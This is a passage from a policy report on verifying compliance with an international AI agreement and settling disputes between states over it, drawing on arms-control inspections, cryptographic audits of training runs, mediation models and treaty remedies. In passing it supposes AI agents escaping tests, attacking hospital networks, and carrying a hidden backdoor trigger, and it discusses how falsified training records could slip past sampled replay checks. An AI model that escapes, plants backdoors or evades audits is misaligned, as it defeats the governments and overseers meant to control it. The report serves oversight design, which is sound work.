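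The opposing state sees only the expert's answer, so it can't detect mistakes such as a misread time stamp. In an AI case, it would help to let both states comment on the questions and the method before the expert starts, and to have two experts work separately before comparing their answers. The questions should also be narrow enough to check, such as whether any agent using a particular account contacted the hospital's network between 02:00 and 05:00 on a given day.

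### Closed hearings and the fairness objection

Closed hearings at the ICJ exclude only the public. Some national courts also exclude the opposing party and let a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, argue on its behalf.

Britain adopted this system after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1996 on the case of Karamjit Singh Chahal, whom the government wanted to deport on security grounds. He had been able to put his case only to an advisory panel, without a lawyer and without knowing much about the evidence. The court found this inadequate and pointed to Canada's use of security-cleared counsel. Once the special advocate has seen the secret evidence, he or she needs permission to discuss it with the excluded person.

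The objection is that the people who know the facts cannot respond to the evidence. If a closed file showed that an agent sent a lot of data abroad at three in the morning, one of the company's engineers might immediately recognise a scheduled backup, but the special advocate wouldn't know to ask about one. Lord Kerr, a judge of the British Supreme Court, warned in 2011 that evidence protected from challenge "may positively mislead".

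Courts have answered the objection by setting limits on the procedure:

- In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that detainees must know enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions, even if the evidence stays secret.
- In 2011 the British Supreme Court refused to allow closed evidence in an ordinary claim for damages unless Parliament authorised it, which Parliament did in 2013.
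- In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on sanctions against a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi. If the authorities will not show their evidence even to the judges, the judges must decide without it.

These cases protected individuals, some of whom faced years of detention, so their legal reasoning doesn't transfer directly to a dispute between governments, but the same practical problem arises. A government that has had no chance to answer the evidence will probably reject the result, and nobody can force it to comply. At a minimum, the panel should tell the responding state which system was involved, what it allegedly did and on what date.

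A special advocate for China or the United States would have to be a lawyer from a third country whom both governments trusted. For technical questions, an outside expert is usually better, because the answer depends less on argument. Closed hearings make more sense when the panel has to judge a witness's credibility, such as that of an employee who says managers ordered a cover-up.

### Managed access at chemical sites

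Inspectors face a similar difficulty when they visit a site. They may need to find out whether a factory makes nerve agent without learning the recipe for a lawful product or seeing the missile in the next building. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through managed access, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the full rules. The inspected state may:

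- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment;
- log off computers;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether certain listed chemicals are present;
- have the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings at random, instead of seeing them all;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

A state that uses these protections to give less than full access must make every reasonable effort to address the concern in another way, for example by partly lifting a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may not use the protections to conceal a violation. Inspectors must begin with the least intrusive method they find acceptable and may not keep irrelevant material.

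Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that British officials who held practice inspections at government sites concluded that no building was too sensitive to allow some kind of access. They also found that inspectors grew suspicious when the hosts were too helpful. The practice inspections in Britain and elsewhere used teams of about ten people, but a large site could need many more. One workshop exercise assumed 30 inspectors for a chemical complex of about 700 acres.

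An AI agreement could copy much of this. Inspectors could choose computer racks at random, and software could report whether a prohibited file was present without revealing the other files. But the agreement could not include the right to log off the computers, because they would hold most of the evidence.

The timetable would also need to change. According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), up to 108 hours can pass between the team's arrival in the country and the start of the inspection, which then lasts up to 84 hours. Inspectors watch the exits while they wait, but they may not inspect people leaving the site, so someone could carry out a disk in a pocket. Exit checks like those in the MIRI draft would not stop someone from deleting data.

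An AI agreement should therefore require the company to make an encrypted copy of the relevant records within about an hour of the request. The copy would stay on the site, and opening it would require one key from the host government and another from the inspectors. The two sides could then argue about access for four days without losing the evidence.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

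No state had used its right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention by July 2025, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members of the OPCW, which administers the convention, had instead asked for ad hoc missions in Syria, Britain, Ukraine and elsewhere.

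Ralf Trapp, a former senior OPCW official, suggests that governments saw too much political risk in requesting an inspection, and that a badly run one might have damaged the mechanism itself. His *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) also describes a special rule that, from 2013, let any member name a suspected Syrian site for inspection, which the Executive Council could not stop. Nobody used that rule either, so fear of losing a vote can't be the main explanation.

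States were probably reluctant to request challenge inspections partly because they wanted to protect their intelligence. The information a state has to supply with its request could expose a source, a problem that Tucker also names. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) asks why, if its intelligence was specific enough, the United States bombed Syria after the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018 instead of requesting an inspection. One possible answer is that a government can choose a target without revealing how it found it.

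The missions in Syria had the Syrian government's consent and got inspectors into the country quickly, but the OPCW's members had not negotiated the missions' terms of reference. The missions depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and Trapp thinks this left them open to accusations of bias and poor procedure.

Neglected paperwork could also delay a real inspection. In May 2025, 51 member states had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their territory, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by scheduling a few inspections every year at sites chosen at random. A visit would then not imply an accusation, and both governments would have to keep their inspection arrangements ready for use.

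### Information barriers and the warhead test

Even a brief look at a nuclear warhead may reveal too much to an inspector. An information barrier is a sealed device that measures a secret object and shows only a simple result, such as a green or red light. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed such devices for plutonium from dismantled weapons. The two governments never put the system into use.

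The host worries that the box secretly records the measurement, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged the light. One remedy is to build several identical devices together. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. Even a trustworthy device, however, cannot distinguish a real warhead from a lump of the right material if it tests only for general properties, such as the presence of enough plutonium.

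*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a test in which the secret measurement never exists in readable form. The test is based on the zero-knowledge proof, a computer science method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose a host has two cups with 37 marbles in each and wants to prove to an inspector that the cups hold the same number without revealing it. Out of the inspector's sight, the host puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector then chooses which cup to empty into which bucket and counts the marbles in each bucket. Both hold 100, and the inspector still doesn't know how many were in each cup.

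If the cups held 37 and 30 marbles, the host could put 63 and 70 in the buckets and hope that the inspector paired 37 with 63 and 30 with 70, so that both totals came to 100. The other pairing would give 107 and 93. The host has an even chance of going undetected once, but only about a 3 per cent chance of going undetected five times in a row.

The warhead test works in the same way:

1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead that they believe is genuine, perhaps one that the inspectors have chosen from a deployed missile.
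2. The host secretly preloads sets of neutron detectors with the negative of the reference warhead's image. Where the warhead would let many neutrons through, the detector starts with a low count, and where it would block them, the detector starts with a high one.
3. The inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item under test.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through each object and adds to the counts.
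5. If the objects match, all the detectors finish with about the same total, so the image is blank except for random noise. A fake leaves a pattern.

The method reveals nothing about a warhead's design unless the host cheats, in which case it may expose part of the design along with the fraud. In computer simulations, it detected the removal of about half a kilogram of tungsten from a test object. In 2016 Goldston, Glaser and two colleagues reported a working experiment with patterns of metal cubes, which is still a long way from a test on real warheads. The method can only compare objects, so it fails if the reference warhead is a fake.

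### Fingerprints of a training run

Comparing two AI models is easier because they are files. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, its fingerprint. A registered fingerprint can identify a model because nobody can practically find a second file with the same fingerprint. Nor can anyone practically reconstruct the file from its fingerprint.

But changing even one of a model's weights produces a completely different fingerprint. A mismatch shows only that the files differ, so a company could make a trivial change and truthfully deny that the two models are identical. To decide whether one model is a modified copy of another, the expert would have to compare the weights themselves inside a secure facility.

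A fingerprint also says nothing about how the company trained the model. For that, the company has to commit itself to its training records in advance, so that it can't rewrite them after a complaint. A procedure for two governments might look like this:

1. The company divides the training run into short segments. For each one, it saves the state of the model at the start and end and lists the data used in between.
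2. It fingerprints all the segments, combines the fingerprints into one and deposits that number in a third country.
3. Each government then reveals a random number that it had sealed beforehand. Together the two numbers determine which segments to check, so neither the company nor either government can choose them.
4. The company sends those segments to a data centre that both governments trust.
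5. Technicians there check the fingerprints, reload each starting state and repeat the training.
6. They compare the result with the recorded end state, report whether it is close enough and erase the data.

The results need only be close, because AI chips do not always produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a calculation. Researchers developed several prototypes and designs of this kind in 2026. *SciCheck* (2026) judges the error relative to how far the model changed during the segment. It picks the segments using a random value that doesn't exist until after the company has committed itself, such as the fingerprint of the next block in a blockchain. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee replays part of the training, and the company that did the work gets paid only if every sample passes.

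*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a website that collects records from developers as they train their models. The site compares fingerprints of the training data with a library of known texts, which could help if an agreement prohibited certain material. Developers can also submit their test results, but the site does not check how they scored the tests. *AIBoMGen* (2026) signs and fingerprints records of training jobs run on its own platform. It handles only fairly simple models that work with tables or images.

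None of these systems was designed for hostile governments, and most would reveal too much. Under *OVIG*, for example, the customer publishes the starting model, the data and the training method. An AI company would want to keep all three secret, so the governments would still need a trusted data centre to run the check.

### How many samples are enough

Suppose a company has falsified a share *f* of its training steps. One random sample misses the falsified steps with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent samples all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

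1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If the company falsified 1 per cent of the steps and the technicians check 300, the chance that they check at least one falsified step is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so 300 samples work equally well for a run of 100,000 steps or ten million.

| Share of steps falsified | Chance that 300 samples catch it | Samples needed for 95% |
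|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The sampling is strong evidence against large-scale fraud, such as inventing half a training run. It is much weaker evidence against a small but important change, such as a few training steps that teach a model to ignore its safeguards when it sees a secret phrase.

The formula assumes that the company committed itself before anyone drew the samples, that the draw was random and that a replay always exposes a falsified step. If replays expose only half of falsified steps, the chance of detection with 300 samples falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Replays can also wrongly flag honest steps. If this happened to one honest step in a thousand, about 26 per cent of honest companies would fail at least one of the 300 checks. A failed sample should therefore lead to a second replay on different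 equipment before any finding of breach.

Storage creates another difficulty. Technicians can replay a step only from a saved state of the model, and a model with a trillion parameters might need around 14 terabytes for each one. For a run of 100,000 steps, longer segments save storage but make the check more expensive:

| Steps in each segment | Storage for the whole run | Share of the run repeated to check 300 segments |
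|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 million terabytes | 0.3% |
| 10 | 140,000 terabytes | 3% |
| 100 | 14,000 terabytes | 30% |

In the second and third rows, *f* is the share of segments that contain a falsified step. A company that kept its fraud within a few long segments would be harder to catch than one that spread it across many.

*SciCheck* saves storage by drawing samples regularly during training and deleting the other segments. This would work for routine monitoring, but an investigator could not go back to a particular day. A sensible compromise would be to sample throughout the run and also keep a smaller number of saved states for a year.

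The same idea could help test an agent's log. Technicians could give the registered model the input recorded in the log and check whether it produces the recorded output. This might have exposed some of the false records in the Hugging Face incident. The test would be difficult because models often choose among possible outputs partly at random, so the company would also have to record the random choices.

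### What is ready and what is years away

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for ways governments could check each other's large-scale AI work that would work even against a state determined to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) addresses much the same question. Both papers find that the methods closest to being ready rely on people, while most of the technical ones need years of research.

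| Method | State of readiness |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Could start soon, but depend on how many people know and whether they stay loyal |
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Could start immediately if governments opened their data centres |
| Secure processors attached to existing AI chips | Scher and Thiergart thought one version would take less than two years to design and test |
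| Sensors that measure a data centre's power use | Need new equipment and better ways to match power use to particular work |
| Security features inside AI chips | Pose unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Replaying training in a jointly trusted data centre | Needs a facility that two rivals trust, and tests for records designed to fool the replay |
| Testing a model in a sealed environment on a chip | Basic versions are close, but may not withstand a well-resourced state |

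The trusted data centre may be the hardest part. Each government would worry about hidden flaws in chips that the other could have tampered with, and a single leak could give away a company's best model. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order", but they point out that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't yet exist. For an early agreement, two experts in a guarded room with an isolated computer may be enough to settle small questions, such as whether two files match.

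Even a perfect replay covers only the computing that a company has declared. The company could submit honest records for one data centre and train a prohibited model in another, and every sample would pass. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared computing as a separate problem. Inspectors would have to show that the declared work accounts for all the capacity of the known data centres, and then look for hidden ones by other means. Finding hidden data centres is becoming harder as companies learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites.

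The proof also does not show that a model is safe. An inspector might establish that a company stayed within a computing limit or that a model scored below a certain level on a test for weapons knowledge. Baker and colleagues leave it to further research to determine whether the limit or the test prevents the danger. If two governments agree on a poor test, a company can pass it honestly and still release a dangerous model.

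### When the accuser has the secret

Sometimes the complaining state has decisive evidence but won't reveal it for fear of exposing the source, as with the American intelligence on Russia's 9M729 missile.

A government that reveals intelligence about a violation may expose how it got that intelligence. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that an international body can ease this problem by receiving intelligence, checking it and acting on it without passing it on. They studied intelligence that governments gave to the IAEA. After the agency became better at protecting such material, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret, because much else changed in the same period.

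In February 1993, for example, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, had American satellite photographs shown to the agency's board in a closed session. They supported the agency's suspicion that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste sites. Seeing this evidence enabled the board to back his demand for a special inspection, but North Korea refused to let inspectors into the sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

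A neutral body can also protect the accused. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency found that they were forgeries and told the Security Council in March. If the United States had shown the documents only to its allies, the mistake might have gone uncorrected for longer.

But Carnegie and Carson recognise that this arrangement gives influence to the governments with the best intelligence, since they choose which suspicions to share with the agency. The imbalance would be smaller in a US–China dispute because both countries have large intelligence services, but the third-country experts would still depend on what the two governments chose to show them.

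Secret intelligence is most safely used to guide investigators to evidence they can discuss openly. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia let prosecutors accept confidential information as a source of leads and protected its origin. An AI panel could do the same. If an intercepted message suggested that a company had noticed its agent's attack on 4 May, the expert could request the company's alarm records for that day without mentioning the message.

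Hearings can become unfair if investigators accept too much evidence in confidence. In 2008 judges at the International Criminal Court halted the trial of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, for several months. Prosecutors could not disclose material that might have helped his defence because they had collected about 200 documents in confidence, mostly from the UN. The panel's experts should therefore have the right to tell the responding state about anything in its favour, even if they have to leave out the source.

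A state with good evidence of its own can bring a complaint without using secret intelligence. In November 2026 Ukraine published a national report on Russia's use of riot control agents as weapons. According to the British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the OPCW's staff confirmed that the report's method met their own standards. Britain still wants the OPCW itself to identify those responsible, because Ukraine is at war with Russia and so isn't a neutral investigator, even if its method is sound.

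A government whose hospital was hit by an AI attack could follow this example. Its engineers would analyse the traces the attack left on the hospital's network, and a neutral expert would check how the engineers collected and interpreted them. If the government also had an informant inside the company, it could keep that person out of the case unless the traces proved too weak. In that case, the expert could interview the informant in private and report only whether the account was credible and matched the records.

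## Binding and non-binding results, and what may follow them

The two governments need a rule for what they must do once a panel or neutral expert has reached an answer. They have a legal duty to carry out a binding result, even if nobody can force them to. A non-binding result only informs or advises them. The table lists the main possibilities, from weakest to strongest.

| Result | Legal effect | Example in an AI dispute |
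|---|---|---|
| Private agreed statement | Usually none, unless it contains a definite undertaking | An agent escaped from a test, and the company has closed the gap |
| Published findings of fact | None, unless the parties agreed beforehand to accept them | The agent copied files from a hospital between 02:00 and 05:00 |
| Recommendations | The parties may refuse them, but a treaty can require them to give reasons | The company should test its agents on an isolated network |
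| Interpretation for the future | Binding if both parties adopt it or have let another body issue it | Any intrusion into a hospital is a "serious incident", even an accidental one |
| Interim order | Binding until the case ends, if the agreement makes it so | The company must not release a model's weights before the ruling |
| Binding award | The parties must carry it out | The company must withdraw the model, and the responding state must pay for the damage |

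One procedure can produce several of these results. Under Article 33 of the UN Watercourses Convention, a 1997 treaty on shared rivers, a fact-finding commission can also recommend a solution, which the states must consider in good faith. States can instead accept the ICJ's jurisdiction, in which case the judgment is final and neither side can appeal.

An interpretation that applies only to future conduct suits disputes about wording, because the responding state can accept a clearer rule without admitting that it broke the old one. In the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, a research division of the Technical Body would provide such interpretations, clarifying the boundary between permitted and restricted AI research when a government or company asks.

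Even a binding judgment may change little. When the United States refused to comply with the ICJ's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, Nicaragua turned to the Security Council, which can act on such refusals under the UN Charter, but the United States vetoed a resolution on the matter. China has the same veto, so neither government could use the Council to enforce an AI ruling against the other.

### Why a mediator may do as well as an arbitrator

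A government with damaging records may share more of them if the result can't bind it, because a court can order it to pay after an admission, while mediation may lead only to a private promise to improve a safeguard. A mediator can also deal with political commitments, which give a court little to enforce. All the present US–China promises on AI are political commitments. And a government can still reject a binding award, as India did with the Indus awards.

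*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) gives a mathematical argument for mediation. In its model, two states dispute something valuable. Each knows whether it is strong or weak, but not whether its opponent is. They can divide what they are disputing peacefully or fight a war that destroys part of it.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, war would destroy 20, and each state has a 60 per cent chance of being strong. Two equally matched states would each expect 40 from war. If a strong state fought a weak one, the strong state would expect 70 and the weak one 10. A strong state that doesn't know whether its opponent is strong therefore expects 52 from fighting (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40), so it rejects an equal split, which would give it 50.

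A third party could ask both states how strong they are and give more to a strong state that faces a weak one. But weak states would then claim to be strong. To discourage this, the third party must sometimes walk away when both claim to be strong, even though they will then fight.

With these numbers, the best arbitrator would award a strong state about 63 against a weak one. The strong state would rather fight for 70, but the arbitrator can enforce the award. A mediator has no such power and gets round the problem by keeping the strong state uncertain:

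1. When a strong state faces a weak one, the mediator proposes 70–30 two-thirds of the time and 50–50 the rest of the time.
2. When both states are strong, the mediator proposes 50–50 in four cases out of nine and otherwise quits.
3. A strong state that receives a 50–50 proposal can't tell which kind of opponent it has. Given how often the mediator makes each proposal, there is a one-third chance that the opponent is weak.
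4. Fighting is then worth 70 ÷ 3 + 40 × 2 ÷ 3 = 50, so the strong state has no reason to refuse.

Over many disputes, a strong state still averages about 63 against weak opponents. War breaks out in 20 per cent of disputes under either the mediator or the arbitrator. It breaks out in 30 per cent if the two states tell each other their strength directly, because a weak state then gives away more by being honest.

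In the model, the best mediator always matches the best arbitrator. Whether either of them does better than direct talks depends on two ratios. Let *q* be the chance that a state is strong, *p* a strong state's share in a war against a weak one, and *θ* the fraction of the prize that survives the war:

λ = *q* ÷ (1 − *q*)

γ = (*pθ* − ½) ÷ (½ − *θ*/2)

The first ratio, λ, is the odds that an opponent is strong. The second, γ, is what a strong state gains by fighting a weak opponent divided by what it loses by fighting a strong one, both measured against an equal split. If λ is at least as large as γ, both states accept an equal split and need no mediator. If λ is smaller than γ, mediation prevents more wars than direct talks when λ is more than half of γ or when γ is less than 1. In the example, λ is 1.5 and γ is 2.

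### Secret arming before the dispute

The model takes the two states' strength as given. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) adds an earlier stage in which each state secretly decides whether to pay for weapons. If talks make war less likely, arming becomes less risky, so more states may arm. In this model, direct talks settle more of the disputes that arise, but they encourage so much arming that war becomes more likely overall.

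Mediation avoids this problem. The mediator sometimes hides a state's weakness, so weak states get better terms and have less reason to arm. If weapons cost 14 in the earlier example, the formulas imply that without talks each state has a 60 per cent chance of arming and the chance of war is 36 per cent. With the best mediation, those figures fall to about 53 and 25 per cent. Meirowitz and colleagues find that direct talks would make both figures higher than they are without talks.

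### Which assumptions fail for AI

In both models, the mediator must be neutral, keep secrets and be willing to quit. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that a mediator who always keeps looking for a settlement may do no better than direct talks. A third country that mediated between China and the United States might find it very hard to quit if it feared a military confrontation.

A mediator's threat to quit works only if failed mediation hurts both sides. In a dispute over an AI warning that was never sent, failure usually leaves things as they are, which suits the state accused of not sending it. An agreement could fix this by automatically imposing a small penalty on both governments when mediation fails, such as loss of access to shared testing facilities.

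The assumption that the parties are dividing a prize is harder to fix. They can bargain over compensation or the date of a new test, but they can't compromise on whether an agent attacked a hospital. The mediation models also assume that the mediator can't check what each state claims. In an AI dispute, an expert could compare two model files or replay part of a training run, so relying on the parties' word would waste a chance to check.

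Confidentiality may also harm people outside the talks, who are left out of both models. If a mediator conceals that an AI system's safeguards have failed, the two governments may stay on good terms while hospitals in other countries remain exposed to the risk. An AI mediator should therefore have to pass on urgent safety warnings, even if governments then confide in it a little less.

The arming model fits military AI better than civilian AI, because armies hide their systems while companies advertise what theirs can do. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open what would happen if states could observe each other's arming more easily. The models are a good argument for private meetings with a mediator, but they don't show that an AI agreement can work without binding decisions.

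### The record of binding settlement

Studies of real disputes give more support to courts and arbitrators. Mitchell and Hensel found in *International institutions and compliance with agreements* that states were more likely to keep an agreement when an international institution had helped settle the dispute, especially by a binding method. Gent and Shannon (2010) found in *The Effectiveness of International Arbitration and Adjudication* that binding methods end more disputes than the alternatives.

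Governments choose whether to send a dispute to arbitration or a court, and they rarely do. The Issue Correlates of War research dataset records 935 peaceful attempts to settle 270 disputes over maritime areas. Governments used arbitration or a court in only 29 of these disputes, about 11 per cent. Mediation is much more common. According to figures that Hörner and colleagues cite, mediators took part in 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46 per cent of those after 1990.

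This selection can make courts look better than they are. Suppose there are 100 mild disputes and 100 bitter ones, and every method ends 80 per cent of the mild disputes and 20 per cent of the bitter ones. If governments send 18 mild disputes and 2 bitter ones to court, the court ends 74 per cent of its cases and the other methods end 47 per cent of theirs, even though the court is no better at ending either kind.

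The problem probably also arises in practice. *Bargaining Power and the Arbitration and Adjudication of Territorial Claims* finds that states go to court, and comply with the ruling, only when they expect it to reflect the balance of power between them. Domestic politics may matter too. *The Pursuit of Legal Settlements to Territorial Disputes* (2006) tests, among other explanations, whether leaders go to court so that they can blame the judges for an unpopular concession.

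Prawer notes in a doctoral thesis that scholars know little about why legal settlement succeeds so often or whether governments could repeat that success elsewhere. It would be difficult to repeat in disputes over AI. Croco and Appel, who studied territorial disputes from 1945 to 2000, emphasise how clear the relevant legal principles are. Judges can draw on more than a century of border rulings, but they have no rulings between states on escaped AI agents.

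*Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* argues that the best way to enforce an agreement depends on its goals and circumstances, which seems right for AI. The two governments could accept binding rulings on whether one of them sent a notice or kept a record, because they can estimate the consequences of losing. They are much less likely to accept a binding ruling on whether an official ordered an attack, and in that case a panel may be able to do no more than publish its findings.

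### Interim orders

The panel needs the power to order a delay before it knows which side is right. A company can resume a paused training run, but it can't recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them, though a later award may give the complaining state money.

The ICJ can issue interim orders if it appears to have jurisdiction, the rights claimed are plausible, and there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. In March 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the authorities had not told of his right to consular help. The court issued the order within a day, but Arizona executed him anyway. In 2001 the ICJ ruled that its interim orders are binding, which the United States had disputed.

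States have often ignored interim orders, though they sometimes comply without admitting it. In March 2022, 18 days after Ukraine filed its case, the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia continued them. In November 2013, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Russia to release a Greenpeace ship and the 30 people detained with it, in return for a bond. Russia rejected the proceedings, but a domestic amnesty let the detainees leave within weeks, and the authorities released the ship the following year. A state could similarly comply with an order about AI without admitting it if a company postponed a release and cited technical reasons.

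Even a weak suspicion can justify a short delay. If a one-week delay would cost the company $50 million and releasing a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of damage, the expected benefit of the delay exceeds its cost when the complaint has more than a 0.5 per cent chance of being right. But a rival government could meet that threshold with almost any complaint, and could file one after another to keep a competitor's model off the market.

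The agreement should require evidence of a specific danger, such as a failed safety test, before a model's release can be frozen, and the order should expire after seven days unless the panel renews it. A complaining state that acted recklessly should pay for the delay. The procedure must also be fast, because an AI company can publish a model in minutes. In commercial cases, the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce gives an emergency arbitrator five days to decide. Here, a panellist on call would need the power to freeze a release within hours, and domestic law would have to let the responding government enforce that order against the company.

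### Remedies for AI disputes

The simplest remedy in an AI dispute is a corrected notification. A government that sent a late or misleading warning would send a full one, stating when the company and officials learned of the incident. This takes little effort and may help other victims, but it would not stop an AI agent that is still running.

Repeat testing is a suitable response when a safeguard fails. The company would fix the model, and outside testers would repeat the failed test and add new ones that the company hadn't seen, so that it couldn't just train the model to pass. Under Article XIII of the MIRI draft, officials of the Technical Body may test models at their own facilities or in monitored data centres. Other governments would normally get at most a summary of the results, and wouldn't get access to the model unless its owner agreed.

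Extra monitoring makes sense when the panel doubts the company's future conduct, but the agreement should specify when it ends. Otherwise, a remedy for one incident could give the rival government permanent access.

A halt to a training run would be more expensive. A company that rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would pay $4.8 million for each idle day. But it can save the model's state and continue later, so it would lose mainly time and money if the panel was wrong. An order to delete a model would be harder to reverse, and the complaining state could never be sure that the company had deleted every copy.

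Article VII of the MIRI draft also requires an operator to turn off its chips if the Technical Body can't be sure they are free of prohibited work, even without a finding of breach. Inspectors must then confirm that the chips stay off. This gives the responding state a strong reason to make its data centres easy to check. But the United States or China could apparently keep the chips running by using its veto on the Council.

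Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic option that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either government permanently disable the other's chip clusters. This would solve the enforcement problem, but a hacker or a panicking official could also use the switches. If the two governments ever wanted such switches, using them should require both governments' keys or a neutral panel's order, and they should pause the chips without destroying them.

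### What a state may do if the other refuses

If the responding state won't comply, the complaining state may be able to take countermeasures, which would normally be unlawful. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set several limits:

- The responding state must have broken a legal obligation, and the aim must be to make it comply, not to punish it.
- The complaining state must first ask it to comply, give notice of the countermeasures and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.
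- The measures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.
- They may not involve the threat or use of force or violate fundamental human rights.
- The complaining state must suspend them if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a tribunal that can make binding decisions.

A complaining state that suspends its own obligations over a breach that did not occur commits a breach itself. In 1978 French police stopped passengers from leaving a Pan Am plane in Paris because the airline had switched to a smaller aircraft in London. In response, the United States prepared to bar Air France from flying to Los Angeles. Arbitrators later ruled that Pan Am had been entitled to make the switch and that the American response was not clearly disproportionate.

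After Hungary abandoned its share of a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into its own canal in October 1992. In 1997 the ICJ held that Hungary had broken their treaty but that the diversion was not a proportionate response.

In an AI dispute, the complaining state should be able to withhold test results or access to a joint laboratory. It should not stop sending incident warnings, because hospitals and power companies would bear the risk. The agreement could forbid suspending warnings as a countermeasure, much as diplomats keep their protection from arrest when their governments are in dispute.

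A more serious breach may allow the complaining state to suspend or end the whole treaty. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the breach to be "material". A state commits a material breach if it repudiates the treaty without justification or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A hidden training run above an agreed limit would probably be a material breach, but one late notice probably would not.

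Hungary announced in May 1992 that it was ending the Danube treaty, but the ICJ ruled that this was premature because Czechoslovakia's breach began only with the diversion of the river five months later. Suspension would be a poor remedy for most AI disputes because it would free the state in breach from the limits it had broken and stop the inspections that might reveal another breach.

### Retaliation at an arbitrated level

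The WTO has a more controlled procedure. A member that loses a case gets a reasonable time to comply. If it doesn't, the winner may ask to suspend trade concessions of equal value, usually by raising tariffs. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators set an annual limit. Authorisation is then almost automatic, because only a consensus of all members can block it.

Meirowitz and colleagues count 427 disputes brought to the WTO between 1995 and 2011. They liken the WTO's role to mediation because it depends on individual members to enforce its rulings.

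China has won two such decisions against the United States. In 2018 it asked to retaliate against about $7 billion of trade a year over anti-dumping duties, and in 2019 the arbitrator allowed $3.6 billion. In a subsidy case it asked for $2.4 billion, and in 2022 the arbitrator allowed $645 million. China claimed far more than the arbitrator allowed in both cases, which shows the danger of letting the complaining state decide the size of its own response, as the Phase One deal does.

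Retaliation may lead to a payment without ending the breach. After winning a case over American cotton subsidies, Brazil threatened in 2010 to raise tariffs and suspend some intellectual property rights. The United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year to support Brazilian cotton farmers, and kept most of its subsidies for several more years. An AI agreement should not let a government pay to keep a dangerous model running.

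The WTO procedure has also lacked a working Appellate Body since December 2019. Members can't adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can leave the case unresolved indefinitely by appealing "into the void", as lawyers call it.

China's substitute arrangement with the EU and other members, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, dates from 2020. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal and aim to finish within 90 days. Their award binds the parties. By mid-2025 the arrangement covered more than 50 WTO members, counting each EU country separately. In July 2025, arbitrators ruled against China on a central issue in an EU case about Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad.

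The United States has not joined, so the arrangement doesn't cover its disputes with China. To prevent the same deadlock, an AI agreement should make a panel's ruling take effect on a fixed date, even if an appeal is unfinished. The panel should also set limits that fit the subject. A missing warning is hard to value in money, but a panel could suspend the responding state's access to a joint laboratory for 60 days.

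### Protective Actions in the MIRI draft

Article XII of the MIRI draft goes much further. A state may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre if it has "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or imminently intends to. The article applies to countries that never joined the agreement and to those that have left it.

Under the draft, the action must be necessary and proportionate, and force should be a last resort. Except in an emergency, the state must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish a statement that identifies its target and explains what would end the attack. It may not seize territory or try to change the government, and it must stop once the threat has gone. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

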